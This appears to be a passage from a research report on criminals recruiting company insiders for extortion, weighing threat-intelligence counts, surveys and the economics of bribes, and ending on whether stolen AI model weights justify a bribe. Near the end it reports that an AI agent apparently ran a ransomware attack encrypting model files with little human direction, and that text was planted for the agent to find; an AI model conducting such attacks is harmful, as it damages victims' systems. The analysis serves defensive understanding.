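| NordStellar | Unique dark web posts seeking insiders | 12 months | 25 | 25 |

Even Flashpoint's smaller figure for 2025 is about 300 times Intel 471's, so the two firms can't have been counting the same thing. Flashpoint collects from a huge number of chat channels, and most of its October posts came from what it calls mid-tier English-language channels on Telegram. Intel 471 and NordStellar evidently look in fewer places or are more selective about what they include. The totals depend heavily on how widely each firm looks, and none can be scaled up to the whole market.

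The firms also give different impressions of who initiates contact. More than three-quarters of Flashpoint's unique posts in July came from people selling an insider's help, which Flashpoint interpreted as disgruntled employees looking for buyers. But in Intel 471's 2025 sample, seven times as many people claimed to have an insider as claimed to be one. Many of the sellers Flashpoint sees may also be middlemen.

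### What the buyers want

Much of this market serves fraud. Flashpoint says this about the October posts it counted, and the breakdown by industry supports it. Retail had 192 unique posts, telecoms 108, financial services 101, technology 69 and the public sector 26. Healthcare, which ransomware groups regularly target, had two. Flashpoint could not assign another 428 posts to an industry.

Intel 471's October report counted 19 leads in transport, the most of any industry, 17 in technology and 15 in telecoms, while 26 covered several industries or fitted none clearly. A lead could count towards more than one industry. Pogorelec warns that these figures describe the sample and do not measure how common insider threats are in each industry.

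TrendAI, which watched the market for two years, describes what insiders do in each industry. A shop worker can approve a refund while the customer keeps the goods, and the broker takes a percentage. A parcel company employee can record a false "Delivered" scan, which releases the buyer's money to a fraudulent seller, or a false "Return to sender" scan, which reverses a genuine sale. Bank staff can approve payments or switch off fraud checks. Petrol station staff can give criminals time alone with a card terminal to fit a device that copies cards.

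Others sell fixes for problems such as a banned social media account or a bad review, some advertised with fixed prices and expected turnaround times. According to ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*, one buyer wanted a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information, and offered to pay by the day. Daily pay makes sense for parcel fraud, where the same employee can repeat a small favour many times, but not for an extortion group that needs to get into a network once.

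Some brokers find insiders for a fee, and some recruiters pay a bonus to anyone who refers a suitable employee. Payments may be held in escrow or made in stages. Nisos' *The Insider Threat Digital Recruitment Marketplace* (2025) describes Telegram users who offer in the same advertisement to connect buyers with insiders and to recruit new ones. ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a broker recruits the insider and then advertises to other criminals whatever the insider supplies.

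Brokers make it harder to separate fraud from extortion. An extortion group could buy access that came from a bribed employee without advertising or speaking to the employee. SIM swaps are also used for both, since thieves use them to empty bank accounts and Lapsus$ used them to get into companies. Counting only posts that mention ransomware would miss these sales.

A few of Intel 471's examples do look useful to an extortion group, though the two described here are claims by people with something to sell. In September 2025 someone calling himself "betway" claimed to have bribed an employee of an Indian company for access to a Salesforce account with more than 2.3 million customer records. In April 2026 "samsepi0l" auctioned administrator access to a company's systems, and promised an insider who would be available around the clock to verify logins and watch for security alerts. That insider,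 if real, would get the buyer past multi-factor authentication.

Flashpoint has described ransomware as shifting towards "insider-enabled models". This may be true of some groups, such as Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. But the posts Flashpoint counts are poor evidence of such a shift, because many of them concern fraud and the published totals do not separate extortion groups from other buyers.

### Has recruitment grown?

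Security firms have been reporting growth in insider recruitment for about a decade. A report by RedOwl and IntSights found that recruitment on the dark web had doubled between 2015 and 2016, according to WatersTechnology's *Insider Dealing Doubled in a Year as Dark Web Access Got Easier*. Flashpoint told Roberts (2017) that it had seen more recruitment at major British banks since May 2016.

Nisos describes a rapid increase from 2019 to 2024, but most of its evidence doesn't measure recruitment. It carried out more investigations of insiders for its clients, which could mean that it had more clients or that they worried more. It also cites surveys in which the share of organizations reporting insider attacks rose from 66% to 76%, but those attacks include employees who acted alone, so the rise tells us little about recruitment. Nisos also writes that 83% of organizations reported an insider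 attack in 2024, five times as many as the year before. That increase is hard to believe because it would put 2023 at about 17%, far below the 66% Nisos gives for 2019.

Flashpoint's recent numbers, if they are comparable, show no growth. The monthly average was 1,162 in 2025, and the total for October 2026 was 927. Counts for individual industries fluctuate a lot, with retail posts up 42% in October. Flashpoint expected Telegram's bans on criminal channels to push people towards Signal, where outsiders see less, so a falling count could mean that recruiters have moved.

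One report of growth comes from government agencies, which have less to gain from exaggerating. Intelligence Online's *Des groupes cybercriminels tentent de recruter des membres des services de renseignement* (2026) reports that French cyber-intelligence services have seen more attempts to recruit police and intelligence staff since early 2026. The services suspect Moscow is behind some of the offers, so part of this increase may be espionage rather than crime, and none of it concerns companies.

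### Did hackers approach staff at 65% of companies?

The most striking numbers come from two surveys by the research firm Pulse, commissioned by Hitachi ID (later Bravura Security), which sold password and login management software. In the first, in autumn 2021, 48% of respondents said that hackers had approached them or their employees for help with a ransomware attack. In the second, which ran from 7 December 2021 to 4 January 2022, 65% said so.

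Each survey had 100 respondents, all IT and security executives in North America. Even if Pulse had chosen them at random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points. Hitachi ID's *The Rising Insider Threat* (2022) shows that the question also changed between the surveys. The first version asked whether anyone had "been approached directly to assist in planning ransomware attacks". The second dropped "directly" and replaced "planning" with "aiding", which makes it easier to answer yes. The new wording may explain some of the apparent rise in only a few weeks.

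Neither survey question defined what counted as an approach or specified a time period. Email was the most common channel in the second survey, at 59%, and a mass email like the DemonWare sender's would presumably count as an approach even if nobody replied.

The sponsor's descriptions made the results sound more dramatic. Bravura Security's *Hackers Have Approached Employees from Nearly 50% of Businesses* (2021) has an accurate headline, but the text below it says that hackers had approached 48% of "employees and leaders". The difference between a share of businesses and a share of employees matters a lot because the companies were large. Everyone in the second survey worked for a company with more than 5,000 employees, and 73% of respondents in the first came from organizations with more than 10,000, according to Byrd's *Survey* (2021).

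If a company has 10,000 employees and each has a one in 10,000 chance of receiving an offer, the chance that at least one receives an offer is about 63%, close to the survey's 65%. The survey result is therefore compatible with offers being extremely rare for any given employee. It also does not measure how many employees accept.

In the second survey, 49% of the 65 companies whose staff had received an offer had suffered a ransomware attack, compared with 38% of the whole sample. That works out at about 32 of the 65 and six of the other 35. But the survey did not establish whether the offers came before the attacks. LockBit's wallpaper, for example, displayed its offer to companies that LockBit had already attacked. Executives who have dealt with an attack may also be more likely to have heard about such offers.

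Experts doubted even the lower figure. Jon DiMaggio, a ransomware researcher, said in SC Media's *Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?* that there should have been many more arrests and public cases if it were right. The second survey strengthens his objection. About two-thirds of respondents who described an approach said they had told federal law enforcement, which would mean more than 40 reports from 100 companies. Hitachi ID's spokesperson admitted that the first result had caught the company's attention because it was so high.

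The surveys could still be partly right. Executives hear only about offers that somebody reports, so they may have missed some. It seems quite plausible that most very large companies have at least one employee who has received an offer from criminals. But the figures don't support the idea that hackers regularly try to bribe the average worker.

### Newer surveys

Two surveys from 2026 asked workers instead of executives. For one of them, *The state of human risk in 2026* (2026), the email security firm Mimecast surveyed 1,000 US adults in February. Of these, 21% said that an outside person or group had asked them for non-public company information. Competitors were the most common source, at 9%, followed by former colleagues, current colleagues and suppliers. Only 6% (apparently of all respondents) named an anonymous individual, which is probably the category closest to a criminal recruiter.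 Even those individuals may not have been criminals, and a request for a product plan is very different from a request to help with ransomware.

The other survey is less alarming than it sounds. *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) reports a survey by Cifas, a British non-profit that works against fraud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins*, the respondents were 2,000 UK employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff. The 13% includes both people who had sold their login details to a former colleague in the past year and people who only knew someone who had. If one person sold a password and ten colleagues heard about it, all 11 could truthfully say yes. A former colleague is also a less worrying buyer than an extortion group, though they could pass the login on.

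There are other reasons for caution. Cifas writes on another page of its website that "an eighth (18%)" of professionals admit to selling login details, but an eighth is 12.5%. The survey also found that 81% of business owners thought selling logins was justifiable. Business owners are a surprising group to find in a survey of large companies' employees. There may have been very few of them, or some respondents may have answered carelessly.

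### What the counts miss and what they exaggerate

Private offers, like those to Tidy and the Tesla employee, are the biggest gap in the evidence. Intel 471 and NordStellar both think much recruitment happens in private. TrendAI gives this as one possible reason it rarely saw government insiders for sale.

Even the person approached can find it hard to recognise a private recruitment attempt. Mantas Sabeckis, a researcher at Nord Security, told BetaNews that criminals had contacted him on LinkedIn numerous times. He gave the example of a recruiter from Singapore who would not name the employer and wanted to move to WhatsApp. She could have been a criminal or an ordinary headhunter, and he acknowledged that the WhatsApp request was not unusual in itself.

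A leak in October 2026 gave a rare view of the Silent Ransom Group's private messages. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes thousands of them, written between August 2025 and September 2026. Members of the group directed people in the United States whom they called "agents". The FBI had earlier warned that the group's people were posing as IT staff to get access to office computers. The agents were outsiders, so they do not add to the count of bribed employees, but the chats show that an extortion group can secretly organize paid helpers for many months. Some of the victims named in the chats had not publicly acknowledged a breach.

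The archive mixes apparent records of real extortion with boasts and abandoned plans. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, linked some of the addresses to known extortion by the group but could not confirm everything in the chats.

Public posts may make insider recruitment look more common than it is, since many may not be genuine. Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues, who study criminal markets on Telegram, point out that Telegram lacks the stable identities and reputations of older forums. A scammer can therefore sell access to an insider who doesn't exist, disappear and return under a new name. Flashpoint saw many solicitations repeated across several threads with few details, and could not verify the claims. Researchers and police also pose as criminals or willing employees, so some of the requests and offers may be theirs.

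The firms that count these posts also sell monitoring of the same channels. Flashpoint ends its monthly report by inviting readers to request a demonstration, and Intel 471 advertises its monitoring platform alongside its research on cloud insiders. This gives the firms a reason to publish the largest total and to describe posts as threats before anyone knows whether they are real. It does not make the numbers false, and a firm without such a business would have little reason to watch thousands of criminal channels.

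Other firms have repeated these figures. ZeroFox cited Flashpoint's count of 91,321 posts as a sign of how efficient insider recruitment is, although the count doesn't measure whether any of them worked. The investigations firm Kroll cited the 65% survey result to support its claim that recruitment was "far from rare".

### How did the intruders get in?

Records of actual attacks are better evidence than recruitment posts, because somebody has investigated how the criminals got in. Kroll's *Insider Threat Indicators and Detection* (2022) describes a December 2021 case in which a ransomware group recruited one of a company's longest-serving employees, who had answered a post on a hacking forum offering cash for access to corporate networks. This shows that public advertisements can work, which nobody had been able to show for LockBit's wallpaper.

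In 2021, at about the time of the first Hitachi ID survey, Allan Liska of Recorded Future confirmed to SC Media another case in which an employee had agreed to help a ransomware group. The company caught the employee, and the group never paid. Liska had known for some time that groups were trying to recruit insiders, but he had not seen a big rise in ransomware attacks that began with an insider.

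More recent reports also identify methods other than insider recruitment as attackers' main ways into companies. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* lists social engineering, cloud compromise and the abuse of trusted relationships as attackers' preferred methods in 2025. CISA found that Medusa's attackers relied mainly on phishing and exploiting unpatched software, even though someone claiming to represent Medusa tried to bribe Tidy.

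Investigators probably miss some bribes, because an employee can pass one off as a phishing mistake or a stolen password. But hidden bribery would have to be very common for Finfrock, the former Tesla investigator, to be right that insiders help in the vast majority of attacks. Investigators regularly find that outsiders got in through stolen logins, fake help-desk calls or unpatched systems.

This evidence does not establish a reliable rate of insider recruitment. The posts cannot be matched to attacks, the surveys measure offers rather than acceptances, and investigators cannot reliably tell a bribed employee from a tricked one. Recruited insiders probably start a small minority of extortion attacks, but the evidence would look much the same whether they started one in 1,000 or one in 50.

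## When is it worth bribing an employee?

Recruited insiders seem to start few extortion attacks, and cost may be part of the reason. A gang can usually get into an ordinary company more cheaply without an accomplice, and a share of an ordinary ransom is worth surprisingly little to the employee. At a large, well-defended company, the ransom could be much bigger and the cheaper methods fail more often. In October 2025, Coveware predicted that this difference would push gangs towards bribery.

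### Coveware's argument

Coveware began its analysis with the bribe Medusa offered to the BBC journalist Joe Tidy. Insiders had helped steal data before, but Coveware thought it significant that an ordinary ransomware-as-a-service group was now trying to bribe someone so it could encrypt a company's files. Such groups had almost always been opportunistic.

Coveware's explanation was that extortion had become less profitable. Operators were paying for leak sites, data storage, access brokers and call centres that harass victims, while affiliates demanded larger cuts and fewer victims paid. In the third quarter of 2025, victims paid in 23% of Coveware's cases, and in 19% of those in which the attackers had only stolen data, both record lows.

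Coveware expected groups to pursue large companies that could afford large ransoms. These companies tend to patch their software and get other security basics right, so opportunistic attacks often fail against them. Coveware called social engineering and bribery "often the only way" into such networks.

The argument for bribery is weak where it assumes that large companies will pay. Coveware itself reported that they were increasingly refusing, and that groups which choose only rich targets spend more on each attack and get paid less often. Akira, a group that attacked companies of all sizes, did better than average by making many modest demands. Coveware seems to have seen bribery as something gangs would try because their usual business was failing, and it warned that attacking larger companies might not be profitable.

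### What happened in 2026?

Part of the prediction came true. Veeam, Coveware's parent company, reported in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that organisations with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% in the first. Social engineering became the most common way for attackers to gain access.

Bribery did not noticeably increase, though. The only attempted bribe that Veeam describes is still the one at the BBC. Veeam's chart of how attackers got in has no category for insiders, so a few bribes could be counted as stolen logins, but probably not enough to amount to a major shift.

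Large companies also kept refusing to pay, at least when the attackers had only stolen data. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) covers five campaigns by CL0P, a group that buys a newly discovered flaw in widely used business software and steals data from as many of the software's users as possible. Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, about 20% in early 2023, and about 2.5% later that year, after CL0P exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit. In 2024, none of the victims Coveware dealt with paid.

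Very few victims paid in CL0P's fifth campaign, in 2025, even though the data was sensitive and victims often couldn't work out what CL0P had taken. In 2021, those conditions would have made many of them pay. Coveware thinks companies have learned that paying doesn't spare them from lawsuits or from having to notify regulators, and doesn't stop criminals from keeping the data.

A low payment rate hurts a briber more than it hurts CL0P. With 2,000 to 3,000 victims, CL0P would get 50 to 75 payments even if only 2.5% paid. A bribe gets a gang into one company, so the gang can't make up for a low rate by having many victims.

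Some large victims still pay for silence. The Silent Ransom Group, which tricks law firms' staff by phone and sends impostors into their offices, received payments large enough to raise Coveware's average for the whole second quarter (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). But Coveware's next report, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), again found larger companies less willing to pay millions when their systems were still running. The security firm Check Point similarly found that several high-profile organisations had rejected major demands (cited in Davison, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, 2026).

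So the 2026 evidence supports Coveware's claim about targets, but gives little sign that gangs need bribes to reach them. Good patching may also protect large companies less than it used to. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) argues that AI is shortening the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on companies that haven't installed it. If so, gangs will have another way into companies where they might otherwise have had to bribe an employee.

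### What is a share of the ransom worth?

An insider's expected income from a deal is

U + s·q·b·R

where U is any payment in advance, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, q is the chance that the victim then pays, b is the insider's share and R is the ransom paid.

Coveware reported that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, and that the average payment was $376,941. If the attack were certain to succeed and the gang paid nothing in advance, an insider promised 15% of the ransom, Medusa's first offer to Tidy, could expect 0.23 × 0.15 × $376,941, or about $13,000. At the 25% that Medusa offered later, the insider could expect about $22,000.

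The ransom would have to be about $14.5 million for the same 15% share to have an expected value of $500,000, the amount first offered to the Tesla employee.

Payments have risen a lot since then:

| Quarter | Victims who paid | Average payment | Median payment | Expected value of a 15% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $376,941 | $140,000 | $13,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $591,988 | $325,000 | $18,000 |
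| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,081 | $300,750 | $23,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | $54,000 |
| Q3 2026 | About 20% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | $31,000 |

The payments and payment rates come from Coveware and Veeam. The last payment rate is approximate because Coveware reported only that nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment.

The employee's share of the ransom was worth more than twice as much in the latest quarter as a year earlier. But because victims now pay slightly less often, the ransom needed to give that share an expected value of $500,000 has risen to nearly $17 million.

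The results also depend on whose cases one uses. Veeam warns that Coveware's figures describe the firm's own cases and are not a representative sample. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from GuidePoint, another firm that negotiates for victims. About six of its 29 clients (just under 21%) paid in the third quarter of 2026, with an average payment of $321,000. Averaged over all clients, including those who didn't pay, a 15% share would have been worth about $10,000, down from $18,000 a year earlier, when half of its clients paid. With so few payments, one large settlement could have changed the result.

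Victims are much more likely to pay if the attackers have encrypted their files. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of these victims paid. Applying that rate to Coveware's average payment from late 2025 roughly doubles the insider's expected share, to $27,000. An insider working for a percentage is therefore likely to earn less by only copying files than by helping the gang shut down the company, though copying files also takes less work.

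The ransom paid is also usually lower than the ransom demanded. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* describes a leaked negotiation in which the ransomware group The Gentlemen asked for $250,000 and got $190,000. An insider who expects 15% of the opening demand will therefore usually receive less, even if everything goes well.

The insider has to weigh this income against the risk of losing their job and going to prison. If dismissal alone would cost an employee $60,000, an expected $13,000 isn't worth taking once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 22%. At the wages reported for Coinbase's outsourced support agents, $13,000 would be more than two and a half years' pay.

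### Why averages mislead for large companies

The average applies to a randomly chosen victim of the kind Coveware sees, but a gang doesn't choose whom to bribe at random. Half the victims in Coveware's cases from the third quarter of 2025 had 362 employees or fewer. Even in the second quarter of 2026, when victims were larger, about three-quarters had between 11 and 10,000 employees. Most such companies could not pay a $10 million ransom.

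A few large payments can also raise the average far above the median. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment rose by 176% while the median fell by half. An employee promised a 15% share would have received $22,500 from a median payment that quarter and $282,000 from an average one.

The Silent Ransom Group gives some idea of the size of the largest extortion payments. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group allegedly took that sum from 27 law firms in six months, an average of nearly $7.7 million each. According to Martin, the group mocked a $100,000 offer in one negotiation as "missing a zero" and eventually recorded a $6 million deal. The totals come from the gang itself, and nobody has verified them.

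A 15% share of $7.7 million would be about $1.15 million. If 15% of victims paid, the rate Coveware recorded for data theft in the second quarter of 2026, the expected value of that share would be about $170,000. The group's payment rate was probably higher, since its records list about 50 organisations in all, but those records may leave out firms that never replied.

Large companies can also be much less likely than average to pay a ransom. If only 2.5% of them paid, as in the MOVEit campaign, the ransom would have to reach $133 million for an insider's 15% share to be worth $500,000 on average. The rate would probably be higher with a bribed insider, who can help a gang choose the most damaging files, whereas CL0P took whatever the software held. For a large company, the chance of payment could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to about half, and the model's results depend heavily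 on that guess.

### The gang's side

A gang has to compare a bribe with the next best way into the same company. The expected gain from approaching an employee is roughly

a·G − r·K − C

where a is the chance that the employee accepts, and G is the extra profit the gang then expects compared with its next best method. The chance that the employee reports the offer is r, K is what a report costs the gang, and C is the cost of making the approach.

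For an average victim, G is likely to be negative. Based on Coveware's figures for late 2025, a successful attack brings in an expected $87,000. After giving the operator 20%, an affiliate keeps about $56,000 if they also give an insider 15%, or about $63,000 if they buy access for $6,400, a typical asking price on one forum. The bribe makes sense only if it raises the chance of success enough to make up the difference.

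A bribe might be worth it at a large company. Suppose the ransom would be $10 million and there is a 20% chance that the company would pay it. If outside methods had a 10% chance of success and a willing insider raised that to 60%, the affiliate's expected profit would rise from $160,000 to $780,000, ignoring the cost of the outside methods. These numbers are invented, but they show why a gang might pay much more for a reliable way in.

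The gang still has to find someone who will accept. If one employee in 100 does, the extra $620,000 is worth an average of only $6,200 per approach. If half of those approached tell their employer, making offers is worthwhile only if each report costs the gang less than $12,400, even if sending the offers is free. A report can alert the company and make the gang's other methods, which were worth $160,000, less likely to work. If a report reduces that value by even a tenth, the gang loses $16,000, and the approach isn't worth making.

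If an employee reports the offer, an anonymous recruiter on Signal faces much less direct harm than the recruiter in the Tesla case, who went to jail.

### Insiders are expensive compared with access

Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* found that advertisements typically offered $3,000 to $15,000 for one-off access or a particular piece of information. Recruiters offered insiders at cloud providers up to $10,000, and telecoms staff who would carry out SIM swaps $10,000 to $15,000. They offered logistics insiders $500 to $5,000, and one scheme offered staff in Russian tax offices $1,000 a week. A few advertisements promised five- or six-figure sums.

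The usual range for fixed payments is close to the $13,000 that a 15% share of a ransom would have been worth on average in late 2025. This may be a coincidence, since much of this recruitment is for fraud rather than ransomware. But an employee would do better to take a fixed $13,000, provided the gang paid it promptly, than a share with a 77% chance of being worth nothing.

Buying access from a broker is generally cheaper than bribing an employee. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures the news site The Record cites from Darkweb IQ, a firm that tracks the trade. Prices fell partly because infostealers now supply so many stolen logins. The security firm Cyberint found that most listings in 2024 cost between $500 and $3,000, though a few exceeded $10,000.

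Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) seems to contradict this, with an average asking price of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Most of that increase comes from DarkForums, a site Rapid7 had not included the year before, where sellers ask far more than elsewhere. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum used by ransomware affiliates, sellers asked an average of almost $6,400 for access to companies with average revenue of about $440 million. Buyers may have paid less than these asking prices.

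A login from a broker can also be more powerful than one from an ordinary employee. About a third of the listings for which Rapid7 recorded a privilege level offered control of the victim's whole Windows network, which someone in sales or customer support could not sell.

Brokers charge more for access to the largest companies, according to SANS, a security training organisation, and access to some well-defended companies may not be for sale at all. Attackers would then have to weigh the price of an insider against the cost of tricking someone, which the Cyber Safety Review Board put at only a few thousand dollars for groups like Lapsus$. The Silent Ransom Group spent more, including on forgers and a $3,200 printer for fake identity cards, but these expenses were tiny compared with the settlements it recorded.

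Even buying a secret software flaw can be better value than paying a very large bribe. The flaw CL0P used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the first bribe offered to the Tesla employee, and it got the gang into more than 100 organisations.

A bribe is most likely to be worth the money when a company would pay a very large ransom but is hard to break into any other way. The insider also needs access that the gang can't get by tricking another employee. If a call to the help desk would work just as well, the gang has no reason to share the ransom with an insider.

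### Neither side can enforce the deal

The calculations so far assume that the gang pays what it promised. No court would enforce that promise, and an insider who complained to the police would have to confess. The gang can seldom use the same employee for a second attack, so it would lose little future business by cheating.

If the insider thinks the gang is only 50% likely to keep its promise, the expected $13,000 falls to $6,500. An advance doesn't carry this risk, so a cautious insider should prefer a modest advance to a larger percentage.

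The gang also takes a risk if it pays an advance, because the recruit can keep the money and do nothing. The Silent Ransom Group had similar trouble with the "agents" it hired to enter offices, who were outsiders but on whom it depended in much the same way. Its apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. Some disappeared with the money, and others backed out at the office door.

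If insiders were equally unreliable, and only one in ten did the job, a gang that advanced $10,000 to each would spend $100,000 per success. That is more than the $87,000 it could expect from an average victim in late 2025.

The Silent Ransom Group gave some recruits paid test assignments, and one member suggested explaining the full scheme only to people the group trusted completely. Its leaders discussed tracking agents in case they stole from the group or went to the FBI. Members also talked about setting up a "punishment" group, though the leaked chats don't show that they did. Threats might deter recruits from cheating, but they might also frighten them into going to the police.

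Both sides can limit their risk by starting small, as the gang in Brazil did. A deposit can also help, but the $55,000 that Medusa's recruiter promised Tidy would be too much to risk on an employee of an ordinary company.

Escrow works best when the third party can easily check whether each side has done its part. For example, the third party can test whether a password works and then release a fixed payment. A share of the ransom is harder to handle this way, because the victim may not pay for weeks, if at all. Escrow also gives little assurance when the criminals choose the service, as they did in the Tesla and BBC cases.

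Criminals have trouble trusting each other even when they expect to keep working together. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an affiliate of the ransomware group The Gentlemen who called himself "Azazel". He set up his own leak site, Leakned, and kept the proceeds of extortion instead of passing them through the group's programme. The scheme involved more than two dozen victims. The security firm CloudSEK found two of his servers exposed on the internet, holding several terabytes of stolen data.

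The Gentlemen, one of the most active ransomware groups in 2026, could at least expel an affiliate who cheated, but an insider has no such power. If Azazel had promised an employee 15% of a ransom, complaining to The Gentlemen would not have helped the employee, because the group was not getting its own share.

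## Are an AI lab's model weights worth a bribe to an extortion group?

Bribing an insider at a leading AI developer could be worthwhile for an extortion group, since the developer could have enough money for a very large ransom and defences good enough to stop cheaper attacks. A group that obtained the model weights could demand a ransom from the developer, sell the weights to a competitor or a government, use the model for its own crimes, or publish it. Only the ransom looks likely to cover a large bribe, and no AI developer is publicly known to have paid a ransom for stolen weights.

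### What a thief would get

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect the weights of frontier models, which match or exceed the best models of their time. It focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about training a model, including data, engineering and computing power. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief who obtains the weights avoids nearly all of this expense.

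The thief might not be able to sell the weights for nearly that much. The hackers who stole EA's source code failed to get $28 million for it, although EA had presumably spent a lot writing it.

Running the model also takes computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. It also considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it. A bribed engineer could describe the architecture or copy the developer's software for running the model, which would save the group a lot of work.

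### Demanding money from the developer

An extortion group could easily prove the theft to the developer by sending a short run of numbers from the stolen copy, which the developer could compare with the original file. The same comparison would expose a bluff. In November 2026 the ransomware group The Gentlemen named Nvidia on its leak site and started a ten-day countdown, but IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026) reported that the group had provided no stolen files or technical evidence.

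The largest developers could also afford a very large ransom. Meta expected to spend at least $115 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A $100 million ransom would be less than a thousandth of that.

An AI developer would also have a reason to consider paying. Once someone publishes the weights, the developer can't get them back or control how people use the model. Paying prevents little of the damage from an ordinary data theft, but most of the damage from stolen weights comes from other people using them. A thief's promise not to share the weights would therefore be worth more, if the developer could rely on it.

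Suppose a developer has a 15% chance of paying a $100 million ransom, the payment rate Coveware recorded for data theft in the second quarter of 2026. An insider promised 15% of the ransom could then expect $2.25 million, more than twice what Kriuchkov's group promised the Tesla employee. At the 2.5% payment rate of the MOVEit campaign, the insider could expect $375,000, which some researchers at leading labs can earn in a year. The $100 million is hypothetical, neither payment rate comes from AI companies, and both results assume that the theft succeeds and the gang shares the money. Even so, a ransom of this size could support an unusually large bribe if developers were even moderately willing to pay.

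Model weights are probably not worth a bribe to an extortion group, because a lab that paid the ransom couldn't be sure the thief had deleted every copy. Even if the group's leaders meant to keep their word, an affiliate might not. Azazel, the affiliate Muncaster describes, ran his own leak site alongside The Gentlemen's, so a victim could have settled with one and still had to worry about the other.

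This objection is slightly weaker for weights than for personal data, because weights lose value faster. A Social Security number remains useful to fraudsters for decades, while OpenAI has released several generations of better models since GPT-4. A developer might therefore pay for a promise that only has to hold for a year or so. But the stolen weights would also lose value with every week of negotiation, which gives the developer a reason to stall. A newer model doesn't make an old one less capable of helping with crime, so a developer worried about misuse would want the promise to hold for much longer.

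Large companies have also refused extortion demands when they had a lot to lose. Nvidia did not give in to Lapsus$, and Coinbase refused to pay even though it expected the theft to cost far more than the ransom. A developer that paid for stolen weights would show other criminals that the next model is worth stealing too.

#### Encrypting the weights instead

A group could also lock a developer out of its own model. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes such an attack, which the security company Sysdig observed in July 2026. Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried it out with little human direction. The ransomware, called ENCFORGE, encrypts about 180 file types, including the common formats for model weights and training data. It cannot copy files out of the network, and Sysdig found no leak site.

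Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000, so few victims would have reason to pay much more than that per model. He writes that a company can't restore encrypted models, but also that a backup would bring back an earlier version. Mascellino (2026) explains more clearly in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that the company loses the training done since its last backup. A frontier developer presumably keeps several copies of a finished model, so it would lose little.

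The attackers got in through an old flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and needed no help from an employee. It isn't clear that they hurt anyone. Clark mentions text that someone had planted for the agent to find during its earlier attack on the same system, which suggests that the server was a decoy.

### Selling to a competitor or a government

A well-known AI company would take a huge legal risk by buying a rival's weights from criminals. Many of its engineers would have to work with the stolen model, and any of them could report it. The company could legally hire the rival's engineers instead. RAND points out that they can remember the architecture, though they can't memorize terabytes of weights.

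Companies in other countries may have less to fear from American courts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies said six Chinese AI companies had used distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

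This is evidence of demand for what American models can do, but weaker evidence of demand for stolen weights, because a company can get much of the benefit from distillation without dealing with an extortion group. The original weights would still be worth more than a distilled model, which is only an imitation. But whenever a better model comes out, the company can distill that one too, without anyone having to steal weights again.

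A government is perhaps a more likely buyer, though it may not need a criminal middleman. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, mainly states. A state with its own hackers and spies could steal the weights or approach an employee directly. It might still hire criminals to hide its involvement, as Europol says some states already do. The group would then work for a fee, and the size of the bribe would depend on the state's budget, not on ransoms.

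Any buyer would also want to test the model before paying. The seller could let the buyer ask it questions, but a swindler could do the same by secretly passing those questions to the developer's public service. Part of the file would prove little to a buyer who has no original to compare it with, and a buyer who receives the whole file no longer needs to pay. Escrow wouldn't easily solve this, because the third party would have to be able to run the model. An unreleased model would be easier to prove genuine, since it might do things that no public model can.

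Criminals have places to sell stolen business information. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen corporate data that opened in March 2026. ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations* lists selling details of business agreements to competitors as one way criminals could profit from an insider. But model weights would have fewer potential buyers than a contract, which is useful to anyone who can read it. Only a few organisations could make full use of a frontier model and would dare to buy it. Advertising the weights openly would also attract the police.

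RAND expects that future models could matter to national security, so intelligence agencies would probably join the search for the thief. That should deter a group that makes good money from law firms and manufacturers, but it might not deter every group. According to Martin, members of the Silent Ransom Group discussed recruiting military personnel to spy on submarine-based nuclear forces, though nobody has verified that they tried.

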